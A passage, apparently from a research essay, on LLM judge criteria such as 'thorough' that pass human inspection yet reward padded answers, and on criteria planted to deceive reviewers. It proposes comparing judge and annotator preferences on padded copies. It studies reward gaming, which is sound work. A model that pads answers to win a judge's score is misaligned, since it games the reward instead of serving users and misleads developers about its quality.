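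The readers here were models, and an expert might do better. The planted criteria were also written to deceive, unlike most criteria derived from labels. But a criterion like "thorough" can pass inspection even when nobody meant to deceive, because thoroughness is a real virtue and the fault lies in how a judge applies it. Readers are no better at finding omissions, because no text shows that a penalty is missing.

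A developer can still use a readable criterion to work out what to test. For "thorough", the developer can give both the judge and the annotators a good short answer and a padded copy of it. If the judge scores the padded copy higher and the annotators don't prefer it, the criterion needs rewriting before anyone trains on it. If the annotators do prefer it, the criterion matches their taste but has the wrong name, and the developer has to decide whether a model should learn to pad its answers.
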